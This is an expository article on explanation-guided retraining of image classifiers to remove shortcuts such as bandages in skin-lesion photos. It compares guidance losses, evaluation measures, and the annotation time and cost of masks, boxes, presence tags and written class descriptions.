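# Annotation cost and cheaper feedback for explanation-guided retraining

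## How a model is retrained with feedback on its reasons

Explanation-guided retraining corrects an image classifier with feedback on both its predictions and the reasons for them. An ordinary training set pairs each image with a label, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a skin lesion. This method adds a second annotation that marks what the classifier should use or ignore in reaching that label. Developers mostly use it when a classifier does well on its test images but then fails in practice.

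Researchers working on text were training models with annotators' rationales for their labels by 2007. For neural networks, much of the later work builds on *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which added a term to the training objective that penalises reliance on input features an annotator has marked as irrelevant. Such a term is called a guidance loss.

### Why correct labels leave a shortcut in place

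A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not when the model is in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could guess the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital alone.

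They also built a toy case that shows the whole mechanism. Each training image contains a star or a moon. Stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can separate stars from moons in these images: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and the location. A small fully connected network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved. Nothing in the training data could have steered it to shape, because every label fits all three rules. Held-out images from the same source also fit all three, so the usual test on such images does not expose the problem.

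More labels of the same kind do not stop a model from relying on a shortcut. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out that a corrected label can only change a model whose answer was wrong, and a shortcut gives right answers on the training images.

A skin-lesion set that Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, assembled from a public archive makes a good running example. It has 3,600 training photographs, 1,800 per class. About 900 of the benign images show a coloured bandage beside the lesion, and only ten of the malignant ones do. Consider a rule that ignores the lesion and calls every bandaged image benign and every other image malignant:

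| Group | Training images | Bandage-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, bandage | about 900 | right |
| Benign, no bandage | about 900 | wrong |
| Malignant, bandage | 10 | wrong |
| Malignant, no bandage | about 1,790 | right |

That crude rule already gets about 75% of the training set right. A mixed rule, which goes by the bandage where there is one and by the lesion everywhere else, can do far better. If the model classifies every unbandaged lesion correctly, the mixed rule fails on only ten of the 3,600 images. Koebler and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on these photographs and tested it on images where bandages were equally common in both classes. Its accuracy averaged 74% over the four groups but was only 23% in the worst of them. The group at risk is malignant lesions with a bandage, where each error is a cancer labelled benign.

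Results on the Waterbirds benchmark suggest that labels on the ten exceptions would not be enough to stop the model using the shortcut, even though those examples contradict it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues described the benchmark in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. After standard training, a network labelled every training image correctly, including those 56, but in effect it had memorised the exceptions and still relied on the background. Its accuracy on new images averaged 97.3%, but was only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

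One remedy uses no explanations. If every training image carries a presence tag, a label saying whether it contains the shortcut but not where, training can minimise the loss on the group the model does worst on instead of the average loss. With strong regularisation, this raised the 60.0% to about 85%. But the method needs some training images that break the usual pairing of shortcut and class. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) used a harder version of Waterbirds called Waterbirds-100, whose training set has no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, so there is no minority group to favour. The unguided network classified 43.4% of waterbirds on land correctly. Guidance with rectangles drawn around the birds raised that to 56.1%, which still leaves almost half of them wrong.

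### Explanation maps and the feedback loop

People have to see a model's reasons before they can correct them. An explanation map shows how much each part of an image contributed to the model's prediction. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) uses the terms input attribution and saliency map. The simplest explanation map is the input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel's value changes. Grad-CAM, another common method, weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradient for the class in question, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The resulting heatmap is coarser than an input gradient map. In the skin-lesion example, a bright patch over the bandage is a warning that the model may be relying on the bandage.

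Many guidance losses need a new explanation map for each image at every training step, so speed matters. Ross and colleagues found that LIME, which perturbs an image many times and fits a simple model to the results, took 1.54 seconds for one small digit image, while an input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. Input gradients are also differentiable, so a training objective can act on them directly.

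Friedrich and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a loop of four steps.

1. Select: choose images for review.
2. Explain: run the model on them and produce an explanation map for each prediction.
3. Obtain: show the image, prediction and map to a person, who corrects the label, the reason or both.
4. Revise: retrain the model with the corrections, then start again until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

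The first step is choosing which images to annotate. Active learning, the older practice of asking people to label the most informative images, usually picks those on which the model is least certain. This can miss shortcuts, because they tend to make a model confident. Koebler and colleagues checked this on knee X-rays in which a hospital tag served as the shortcut. The tag appeared in 56% of the images with the most confident predictions, 25% of a random draw and 2% of those with the least confident predictions, so an annotator reviewing the uncertain cases would rarely have seen it.

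Much of the research involves no real person at the third step. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, simulated the user with ready-made outlines of people from the MS COCO image collection. Simulation is a sensible way to compare methods, but it gives little evidence of how tired or hurried annotators would perform.

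Retraining can add either a guidance loss or altered copies of the reviewed images. These copies change the irrelevant region but keep the original label, so that the region no longer predicts the label.

### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

The guidance loss of Ross and colleagues is still the reference point, and it is short enough to give in full:

$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

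Here *n* indexes images, *k* indexes classes and *d* indexes the pixels of an image. The first term is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, where *y* is the correct label and *ŷ* is the predicted probability. It is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The third term keeps the model's weights *θ* small and does not involve explanations.

The middle term is the new one. *A* is a table with a one for each pixel an annotator has marked as irrelevant and a zero for every other pixel. The fraction beside it is the input gradient of the log-probabilities summed over classes. Multiplying by *A* sets the gradient to zero outside the marked region, and squaring the result penalizes any sensitivity inside it, whether positive or negative. For example, if the marked region is a bandage and a small change to its pixels changes the model's output, the term is large,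 and training adjusts the weights until the output depends less on those pixels.

Ross and colleagues shrink gradients in the region the model should ignore rather than enlarge them in the relevant region, because even relevant pixels should have small gradients when the model is far from its decision boundary, and nobody knows beforehand how large those gradients should be. The penalty is also soft and leaves the bandage in the picture, so an annotator's outline can be slightly off.

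Besides the label, the annotator must supply one row of *A* for each reviewed image. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that row contains 50,176 zeros and ones. In practice, the annotator draws an outline and software fills it in. Images without annotation keep a row of zeros and contribute only their labels. The annotator can mark the bandage alone, or mark everything except the lesion. The second option also covers shortcuts nobody has noticed, such as shadows or reflections, but the annotator must know where the right evidence is. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that people find it easier to say what is wrong than what is right. Both options require the shortcut to have a location, so the annotator cannot outline a colour cast that covers the whole photograph.

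The weight λ₁ sets how much the reasons count relative to the answers. Such a weight is usually chosen by trying several values and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy, but this fails when the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are of similar size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a far larger weight outweighed the classification loss so heavily that the model did no better than guessing. The right value differs between projects. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, while Koebler and colleagues used 1 on the skin lesions.

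Their main image test was Decoy MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with a 4-by-4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the shade of the square encodes the digit *y* as 255 − 25*y*, so a zero has a white square and a nine has a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade is random. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set but 55% on the test set, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. With the squares marked in *A*, test accuracy returned to the ordinary level. Decoy MNIST has since become a standard first test, but it is an easy one because the shortcut is small and never overlaps the digit, and a program can generate the masks automatically.

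The results on photographs are less clear. Satriani and colleagues applied the loss to a classifier that sorts pictures of people by gender, marking everything outside the person as irrelevant. The proportion of background pixels that the explanation maps highlighted fell from 0.31 to between 0.19 and 0.23, depending on the map and the selection rule. Accuracy also fell, from 74.6% to between 68.4% and 72.4%. The test images came from the same pool as the training images, so any background cue that helped in training still helped in the test, and a successful correction would lower accuracy somewhat. The reported figures don't show how much of the drop came from this and how much from damage to the classifier.

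### Three units of feedback

An annotator who fills in *A* supplies a region mask, which marks each pixel of an image as one the model should use or ignore. A wrong-reason mark requires only a yes-or-no judgement of whether the model's reason for one prediction is wrong, with no drawing. A concept direction is a vector in the model's internal activations that represents one concept, such as "bandage", across all images, so one correction can apply to the entire training set. These three kinds of feedback have widely different annotation costs, and they let the training procedure change different things.

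### Two measures of a repair

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut presence where it is least accurate. The skin-lesion set has four combinations, and the original model's score is the 23% given above. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires test images tagged for whether the shortcut is present, including enough from the rare group to give a stable estimate.

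Attribution share is the fraction of positive attribution that falls inside a marked region. The literature calls it the energy pointing game score, or EPG, and Rao and colleagues write it as

$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{d} M_{d}\,A^{+}_{d}}{\sum_{d} A^{+}_{d}}$$

where *M* is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and *A*⁺ is the positive part of the explanation map (not the annotation table of the previous formula). With the region drawn around the lesion, a repair should push the share towards 1.

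Neither number is enough alone. Worst-group accuracy covers only the shortcut that someone tagged. A model that stopped relying on the bandage but started relying on another cue could still score well, provided that cue worked in the test images. The score can also rise while accuracy on other groups falls. When Koebler and colleagues balanced the skin-lesion groups by discarding images, worst-group accuracy rose from 23% to 51%, but the average over groups fell from 74% to 64%.

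Attribution share has the more serious weakness, because a guidance loss acts directly on the explanation map and can improve it without changing much else. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds, adding a coloured square, a matching background or a colour cast as the shortcut. Losses that constrain the map raised the attribution falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The images are synthetic, so the size of these effects may not carry over to medical photographs, but the gap between the gains in attribution and accuracy is large enough to take seriously.

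The measured effect also depends on the type of explanation map. Friedrich and colleagues retrained a model on ISIC19, another skin-lesion set, using the loss of Ross and colleagues, then scored how strongly its explanations focused on the wrong region. The score halved from 33.2% to 16.6% when measured with input gradients, the quantity the loss penalises, but fell only from 63.6% to 58.9% when measured with LIME. Test accuracy stayed at about 88%, but this overall figure could hide a change in either direction for a small group of patients.

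## What each kind of feedback costs

Most published annotation times come from projects that built large image collections, and few come from explanation-guided retraining. The figures are still useful because people do much the same work in both cases, tagging, clicking on, boxing or outlining something in an image.

### Published prices

The usual time estimate for a hand-drawn mask comes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which crowd workers outlined 2.5 million objects. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reported that outlining took over 22 worker hours per 1,000 objects, or about 79 seconds each. *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) timed two much simpler marks, a single click on an object and a freehand squiggle across it, on another set of everyday photographs. For a tag that only records whether a class is present, it used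 a figure of one second from earlier work.

The time it takes to draw a bounding box depends heavily on the method. Annotators traditionally start at one corner, drag to the opposite corner and then adjust the sides until the box is tight. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, asked annotators to click on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points instead. This cut the time per box from about 35 seconds to 7, and the boxes were just as good.

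A segmentation model can do much of the outlining. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) built SAM, which turns a few clicks into a mask, and timed professional annotators who used it and touched up the masks with a brush and eraser.

None of these projects timed how long it takes to make a wrong-reason mark. The closest task in the box-drawing work, checking a finished box, took 9 seconds. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews another study in which annotators needed about 4 seconds to look over a mask and decide it needed no correction. Checking an explanation map may well take longer than either, because the map is blurry and the annotator has to work out which feature the bright patch refers to.

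A written class description is a short text that describes what each class looks like and what a vision-language model should disregard. One text serves the whole training set, so it adds no annotation time per image. The closest example with a time estimate involves text rather than images. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* estimates that writing and revising a language model's instructions for labelling radiology reports takes 6 to 12 hours, assuming six rounds of one to two hours each. Labelling the 4,200 training reports by hand would have taken an estimated 63 to 126 hours.

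| Feedback | Price per item | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Presence tag | 1 s | one class in one image; Bearman and colleagues |
| Point click | 2.4 s | median for the first object of a class; Bearman and colleagues |
| Yes-or-no judgement | 4–9 s | masks and boxes, not explanation maps; Sporring, Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Box, four clicks | 7 s | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Squiggle | 10.9 s | Bearman and colleagues |
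| Mask drawn with SAM | 14–34 s | Mintun and colleagues |
| Box, corner to corner | 34.5 s | 25.5 s drawing, 9 s checking; Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Polygon mask | 79 s | drawing only; Lin and colleagues |
| Written class description | 6–12 hours, once | estimate from a text task |

### What the seconds include

These times depend heavily on what each project counted. The 34.5 seconds for a traditional box is the sum of two medians. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the median rises to 55 seconds when it includes redrawing boxes that fail the check, and that using averages instead of medians raises the figure to 117. Anyone setting a budget needs the average, because slow items cost money too. The four-click time is safer to budget with because an average is available. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports that drawing took 7.4 seconds on average in Open Images, a much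 larger collection that used the technique for 90% of its boxes.

The 79 seconds for a polygon is probably an underestimate. It leaves out checking and redrawing, and later comparisons have used higher figures for COCO. Mintun and colleagues say their 14 seconds is 6.5 times faster than COCO, which implies about 91 seconds, and one of the studies Sporring reviews estimated 108.

The 14-second average for a mask drawn with SAM may not hold for every object. The average fell from 34 to 14 seconds during the first stage of the project, as the team retrained the model six times on the new masks. Annotators labelled the most prominent objects first in that stage, and the team encouraged them to move on to the next image if a mask took more than 30 seconds. When they turned to less prominent objects, the average rose back to 34 seconds. A bandage is usually large and has a clear edge, so 14 seconds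 is a reasonable guess for it, but a faint pen mark beside a lesion could easily take longer.

Newer timings suggest that proposed masks save little time when the model was not trained on the subject. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a successor model that takes a short phrase and outlines everything in the image that matches it. Its developers timed annotators on images of food and drink, which were not in the model's training data. When the phrase matched something in the image, annotators took 236 seconds to outline every instance by hand and 205 seconds when they started from the model's masks, a saving of 13%. The time fell to 152 seconds when AI verifiers also took over the checking. When the phrase matched nothing, annotators took 71 seconds by hand and 70 seconds starting from the model's masks. The time fell to 30 seconds when people did the checking and correcting as separate tasks, and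 to 6 seconds when AI verifiers did the checking. These figures are for a whole image and phrase, which may involve several masks, so they are not directly comparable to the 14 seconds.

Cheap annotations also contain errors. In Bearman and colleagues' data, workers wrongly called a class absent only 1.0% of the time, but 7.2% of their clicks landed on a pixel of another class.

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) give a price of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a box, which they took from Amazon's price list and did not measure. Wages from another study provide a rough check. For *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), researchers paid crowd workers $2 for each batch of 20 images, and the median batch took 12.1 minutes, which comes to $9.92 an hour, or about $11.90 with Amazon's 20% fee. At this rate, 3.6 cents buys 11 seconds of work and 1.2 cents buys a little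 under 4, so the listed prices more than cover the 7-second box and the 1-second tag.

### The rest of the bill

Drawing is only one part of what a repair costs. The total can be written as

$$C = F + n\,p + V + T$$

where *F* is the cost of finding the shortcut, *n* is the number of items of feedback, *p* is the price per item, *V* is the cost of checking the feedback, and *T* is the cost of testing the repaired model. The price list covers only *p*.

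Making each piece of feedback quicker to give barely reduces *F*. Someone still has to look through enough explanation maps to notice that bandages are the problem before anyone can mark them. Outlining the lesions instead avoids some of this work, because it also covers shortcuts nobody has noticed. But covering the whole training set would require 3,600 lesion outlines, which would take 79 hours by hand or 14 hours at SAM's best speed.

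The cost of testing, *T*, doesn't depend on the feedback either. A developer who bought 36 boxes needs the same tagged test images as one who bought 910 masks.

Checking is different, because *V* usually grows with the number of items and may not fall when drawing gets faster. In COCO, one worker drew each mask, three to five others judged it, and objects with poor masks went back into the queue. For *Visual Genome* (2016), another large collection, three workers voted on most annotations and at least two had to approve. At 4 seconds a judgement, three to five judges add 12 to 20 seconds to every mask. That is modest next to 79 seconds of drawing, but it can more than double the total time for a mask that takes 14 seconds to draw.

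Hidden test images are a cheaper form of control. Papadopoulos and colleagues put one image with a known answer into each batch of ten, and annotators who got it wrong could not submit the batch. Bearman and colleagues used ten test images in every 50. This adds 11% to 25% to the work, plus the cost of preparing the known answers, and it catches careless workers but not individual bad marks. Some work will also need to be redone. *Neglected Free Lunch* reports rejecting and reposting 8.8% of its batches.

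Annotators also have to find what they are supposed to mark. Before outlining began, COCO's workers spent about 20,000 hours listing the categories in each image and another 10,000 marking each object with a cross. The 2.5 million outlines then took about 55,000 hours, at 79 seconds each, so finding the objects took roughly a third of the combined time. Shortcuts also have to be found before they can be outlined. To outline 910 bandages, annotators must first sort 3,600 photographs into those with a bandage and those without.

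### Pricing the skin-lesion repair

The skin-lesion training set described earlier has 3,600 photographs, about 910 of them with a bandage. The table below shows the cost of five ways of buying feedback for it. The crowd rate is the $11.90 an hour worked out above. The specialist rate of $150 is a round figure for illustration, and a real project should use its own rate.

| Feedback | Time | Crowd, $11.90 an hour | Specialist, $150 an hour |
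|---|---|---|---|
| 910 polygon masks at 79 s | 20 hours | $238 | $3,000 |
| 910 masks with SAM at 14 s | 3.5 hours | $42 | $530 |
| 36 boxes at 7 s | 4 minutes | $0.83 | $10.50 |
| 3,600 presence tags at 1 s | 1 hour | $12 | $150 |
| Two class descriptions | 6–12 hours | unsuitable | $900–$1,800 |

The 36 boxes cover 1% of the training set. Drawing them corner to corner would take 21 minutes instead of four, which hardly matters at this scale. At Amazon's listed prices, the boxes would cost $1.30 and the 3,600 tags would cost $43. The row for class descriptions is based on one person writing and revising both descriptions together, at the pace estimated for the radiology reports. It excludes the fees for running the model on the images. A developer who accepts the first draft would spend far less.

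The table lists annotation costs for different kinds of feedback, but it does not show that any of them would repair the classifier. The minimum number of boxes needed is a separate question, and if 36 are not enough, their low cost is no advantage.

The mask rows exclude the time needed to find the bandaged images. Tagging takes one hour and drawing the masks with SAM takes 3.5, so a realistic total is 4.5 hours. If three people then check every mask at 4 seconds each, that adds three hours. The same tags can also be used for worst-group training or for computing a concept direction.

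### How a specialist's rate changes the ranking

Wages change the order of the rows because some kinds of feedback need a specialist. Anyone can recognise a bandage, but deciding where a lesion ends, or describing what makes it malignant, takes training. If the same person did all the marking, a higher wage would multiply every row by the same amount and the order would stay the same.

A dermatologist who outlines lesions with SAM's help is more than five times faster per image than a crowd worker who outlines bandages by hand. But at $150 an hour for the dermatologist, each lesion mask costs 58 cents, against 26 cents for a bandage mask. Outlining bandages by hand is cheaper whenever the dermatologist costs more than about $67 an hour. Changing what the annotator marks can therefore save more money than changing the drawing tool.

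Presence tags can lose their cost advantage in the same way. If only a clinician could recognise the shortcut, tagging 3,600 images would cost $150, whereas crowd workers could outline 910 easily recognised objects with SAM for $42. Class descriptions take less time than 910 polygons, but a specialist who spends six hours on them costs $900, nearly four times what the crowd workers would cost for the polygons.

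The same rate raises the fixed terms of the formula. Suppose a dermatologist spends ten hours reviewing explanation maps and test results, which costs $1,500. If crowd workers supply the masks, replacing all 910 polygons with 36 boxes cuts the total by only 14%, from about $1,740 to $1,500. If the dermatologist would otherwise draw the polygons, the same replacement saves about two thirds. A cheaper unit of feedback therefore saves the most when a specialist would have to do the marking. When crowd workers can do it, the developer may save more by making the search for the shortcut more efficient.

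### From everyday objects to medical images

COCO's categories are things that a four-year-old could recognise, so crowd timings from its photographs should carry over fairly well to a bandage, but there is much less reason to trust them for a lesion. Even marking a concept as absent can be slow when annotators know it less well. In the *SAM 3* tests, annotators working entirely by hand needed 71 seconds for an absent food or drink, partly because they had to find out what the phrase meant. At that rate, 3,600 presence tags would take 71 hours rather than one hour.

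Published timings for medical annotation are scarce. According to two earlier reviews cited in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper on diabetic eye damage, studies rarely report labelling time per image or how much it varies between annotators. One exception is *Learning rate of students detecting and annotating pediatric wrist fractures*, where marking an X-ray took 21.8 seconds on average and correcting it took another 16.8, more than three quarters as long.

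The time saved by a segmentation model varies even more. Sporring describes a physician who outlined hearts on 933 CT scans while a model learned from the corrections. The last ten scans took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 by hand, a saving of 71%. But the early scans were slower, and the physician gained experience along the way, so the figure doesn't isolate the model's contribution. Two radiologists outlined adrenal tumours by hand first and with a medical version of SAM a week later, so practice may have affected that comparison too.

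Other tests found smaller time savings. *Interactive Medical-SAM2 GUI* (2026) reports that four experienced neurosurgeons who outlined brain tumours on three MRI scans saved only 10.1% of their time with a tool of this kind, although three scans are too few for a reliable estimate. Savings can be larger for specialist images outside medicine. In *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026), a geoscientist marked snow avalanches on the same 25 radar images by hand and with a tool based on SAM, and the tool cut the median time by 60%. Because savings vary so widely, a developer with specialist images can't count on the 82% drop from 79 to 14 seconds.

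A short trial would settle much of this for a particular project. Annotating thirty images at 79 seconds each would take about 40 minutes, or about $100 of a specialist's time at the rate used above, and the developer could then estimate the cost using the project's own annotators, images and software.

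## Feedback on single images: masks, boxes and yes-or-no marks

A hand-drawn mask takes about 79 seconds and a four-click box about 7, but a box around a lesion also includes some of the surrounding skin. How much this harms the retraining depends on the guidance loss. Some losses train the model to use evidence from the whole box, while others only penalize evidence outside it.

### Loose boxes and the choice of loss

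Rao and colleagues compared four guidance losses on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO, using boxes around the objects. The contrast is clearest between the L1 loss and the Energy loss. The L1 loss divides the positive attributions by their largest value, so that the brightest pixel scores 1, and then averages the absolute difference between this scaled map and the box:

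$$\mathcal{L}_{L1} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}\left|M_d - \hat{A}^{+}_d\right|, \qquad \hat{A}^{+}_d = \frac{A^{+}_d}{\max_j A^{+}_j}$$

Here *D* is the number of pixels, and *M* is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. The Energy loss is the attribution share (EPG) with a minus sign, so a larger share means a smaller loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Energy}} = -\,\text{EPG}$$

For example, an image might have four cells with attributions of 6, 0, 0 and 0. The object fills cell 1, but the annotator's box covers cells 1 and 2. All the attribution lies inside the box, so the attribution share is 6/6 = 1 and the Energy loss can't fall further. For the L1 loss, the scaled map is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the box is (1, 1, 0, 0). They differ by 1 in one of the four cells, so the loss is 0.25. Training can remove that loss only by raising cell 2's attribution to match cell 1's, even though cell 2 contains only background.

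The table gives scores for this map and three others, assuming a bandage lies in cell 3. It includes the other two losses from the comparison. The outside penalty, adapted from the loss of Ross and colleagues, sums the squared scaled attributions outside the box. Per-pixel cross-entropy averages the negative logarithm of the scaled attributions inside the box.

| Attributions | Attribution share | L1 loss | Outside penalty | Per-pixel cross-entropy |
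|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | infinite |
| (6, 6, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 6, 2, 0) | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0 |
| (6, 6, 6, 6) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |

The map (6, 6, 2, 0) comes from a model that relies partly on the bandage, yet its L1 loss is lower than that of (6, 0, 0, 0), where all the evidence comes from the object. The Energy loss is lower for (6, 0, 0, 0). Per-pixel cross-entropy has no term for anything outside the box, so the bandage does not affect it.

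Rao and colleagues tested loose boxes by enlarging the training boxes by 10, 25 and 50%. They used a B-cos network, whose explanations come from its own computation rather than a separate method. With the Energy loss, the results hardly changed. With the L1 loss, both attribution share and overlap with the box got steadily worse as the boxes grew. The four-cell image shows why. If the box grows from one cell to two and then three while the model keeps using cell 1, the L1 loss rises from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5, but the Energy loss stays at its minimum. If the 50% applied to both width and height, the largest boxes covered 2.25 times the original area, which is much looser than a careful annotator would draw.

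The Energy loss also recovered some of the detail that a box leaves out. Part of the PASCAL VOC test set has full object outlines, so Rao and colleagues could measure how much of the attribution inside each box fell on the object itself. The Energy loss did better than L1 on this measure for every model they tried. L1 did best on intersection over union, which is the area where the bright part of the map and the box overlap, divided by the area they cover together. This is expected because a map that fills the box scores highest.

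These are all measurements of explanation maps, and the enlarged-box test used ordinary photographs without a planted shortcut. The closest evidence on accuracy comes from Waterbirds-100, where Rao and colleagues used normal boxes on 1% of the training images. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 51.1% with L1 and to 56.1% with Energy. Energy's advantage is only suggestive, because it comes from four runs with standard deviations of 1.9 and 4.0 points.

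A loose box can still do harm under the Energy loss if the extra area contains the shortcut. Suppose the bandage lies in cell 2 instead of cell 3. A model that relies only on the bandage then has attributions of (0, 6, 0, 0) and a perfect attribution share of 1. In the skin-lesion photographs, a generous lesion box could easily include a corner of the bandage, so the annotator has to be exact on that side but can be careless where the box borders plain skin.

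Drawing a mask more precisely than the resolution of the explanation map has little value. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 grid, in which each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A guidance loss that acts on Grad-CAM at this layer is limited to those 49 cells, however finely the annotator traced the outline. Input gradients keep the full resolution of the image, so a loss that penalises them can make more use of a precise mask.

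### Marking what to ignore or what to use

The same box can be used to train a model to rely on the object inside it or to ignore that object. Rao and colleagues trained a network to classify the Waterbirds backgrounds instead of the birds. They used the same kind of boxes but treated everything outside them as the right region, and the Energy loss raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8%.

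Most methods, however, either penalise evidence in a region marked wrong or reward evidence in a region marked right, but not both. Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods on Decoy MNIST and on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which puts the same label-coded corner squares on small pictures of clothing. Every training image had a correct mask. The mask covered the square for the penalties and the altered copies, and the digit or garment for the reward. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

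| Method | What the feedback does | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| RRR, the loss of Ross and colleagues | penalises input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| RRR-G | penalises Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| RBR | penalises influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% |
| CDEP | penalises the region's computed contribution | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| HINT | rewards Grad-CAM | 96.6% | 58.2% |
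| CE | adds altered copies | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| Training data without squares | – | 98.8% | 89.1% |

On the clothing images, the input-gradient penalty brought accuracy back to the level of a network trained without the squares. Rewarding attention to the garments did not improve accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that a reward is too weak to overcome the shortcut, since a model can use both the garment and the square.

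The 31-point gap between RRR and HINT overstates the difference between penalty and reward, because the two methods also use different explanation maps. RRR-G and HINT both use Grad-CAM, and the gap between them is 20 points. The small size of the square may explain part of this remaining gap. HINT minimises the mean squared difference between the map and the mask over the whole image. The square covers only 16 of the 784 pixels, or 2%, so even if the map highlights all of it, this adds little to the average, whereas a penalty restricted to the square depends only on those pixels.

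In the same experiments, HINT gained 21 points on the clothing images, reaching about 79%, when the masks covered only the top half of each region. Worse feedback should not help a method that fails with correct feedback. Friedrich and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy, and poor tuning or an unstable loss could have caused the low score with full masks. That score, 58.2%, therefore looks more like an unexplained failure of one setup than proof that rewarding a model for using the right region doesn't work.

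The explanation maps would not have shown the failure either. Friedrich and colleagues scored each map by the proportion of the wrong region that was brighter than a threshold. On the clothing images, HINT lowered this score from 34.8% to 27.8% with Grad-CAM, but accuracy stayed the same. On the digits, it raised the score from 38.7% to 46.8%, yet accuracy rose by almost 18 points.

On the ISIC19 skin lesions, none of the six methods raised test accuracy above the original 88.4%, and RBR lowered it to 80.3%. This is weak evidence against the methods, because Friedrich and colleagues had removed images with the known shortcut, a coloured patch beside the lesion, from the test set. Without those images, test accuracy could show only indirectly whether a method had corrected a model's reliance on the patch.

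The ISIC19 maps show a drawback of marking only what is wrong. After training with a penalty on the patches, an explanation map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, another possible shortcut that nobody had marked. The HINT model's map was concentrated more on the lesion. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of feedback, which makes sense if the budget allows it. If not, the penalty has the better record against a known shortcut, and in the skin-lesion example it is also cheaper because it doesn't need a dermatologist.

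A developer can sometimes correct a finished classifier without starting again. Friedrich and colleagues let networks learn the shortcut for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, and then switched the feedback on. The networks recovered with every method except CDEP and RBR. RRR's accuracy dropped sharply before it rose, so a developer who stopped too early might wrongly conclude that the feedback had damaged the model.

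### When the marks are wrong

Friedrich and colleagues also simulated two kinds of faulty feedback. Incomplete masks covered only the top half of the correct region. Arbitrary masks were small rectangles at the top or bottom edge of the image, where they touched neither the square nor the object. The table shows the change in accuracy from the no-feedback baseline on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, in percentage points.

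| Method | Arbitrary mask | Incomplete mask | Correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| RRR-G | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| RBR | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
| HINT | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| CE | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

The paper describes incomplete feedback as nearly on par with correct feedback. That holds for RRR on the digits, where it gained 19.6 points with half masks and 19.9 with full ones. But it overstates the results on the clothing images, where RRR did 7 points worse with half masks than with full ones, and RBR did 13 points worse.

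Marking only half the square reduced the benefit of altered copies most. When only half the square is randomised, the other half still encodes the label, so CE gained 3.4 points instead of 29.4, and on the digits 6.7 instead of 20. A penalty on half the square works better, probably because a network that stops responding to the top half of a uniform grey square tends to stop responding to the rest too. This might not happen with a shortcut made of distinct parts. For altered copies, then, the annotator should mark too much around the shortcut rather than too little.

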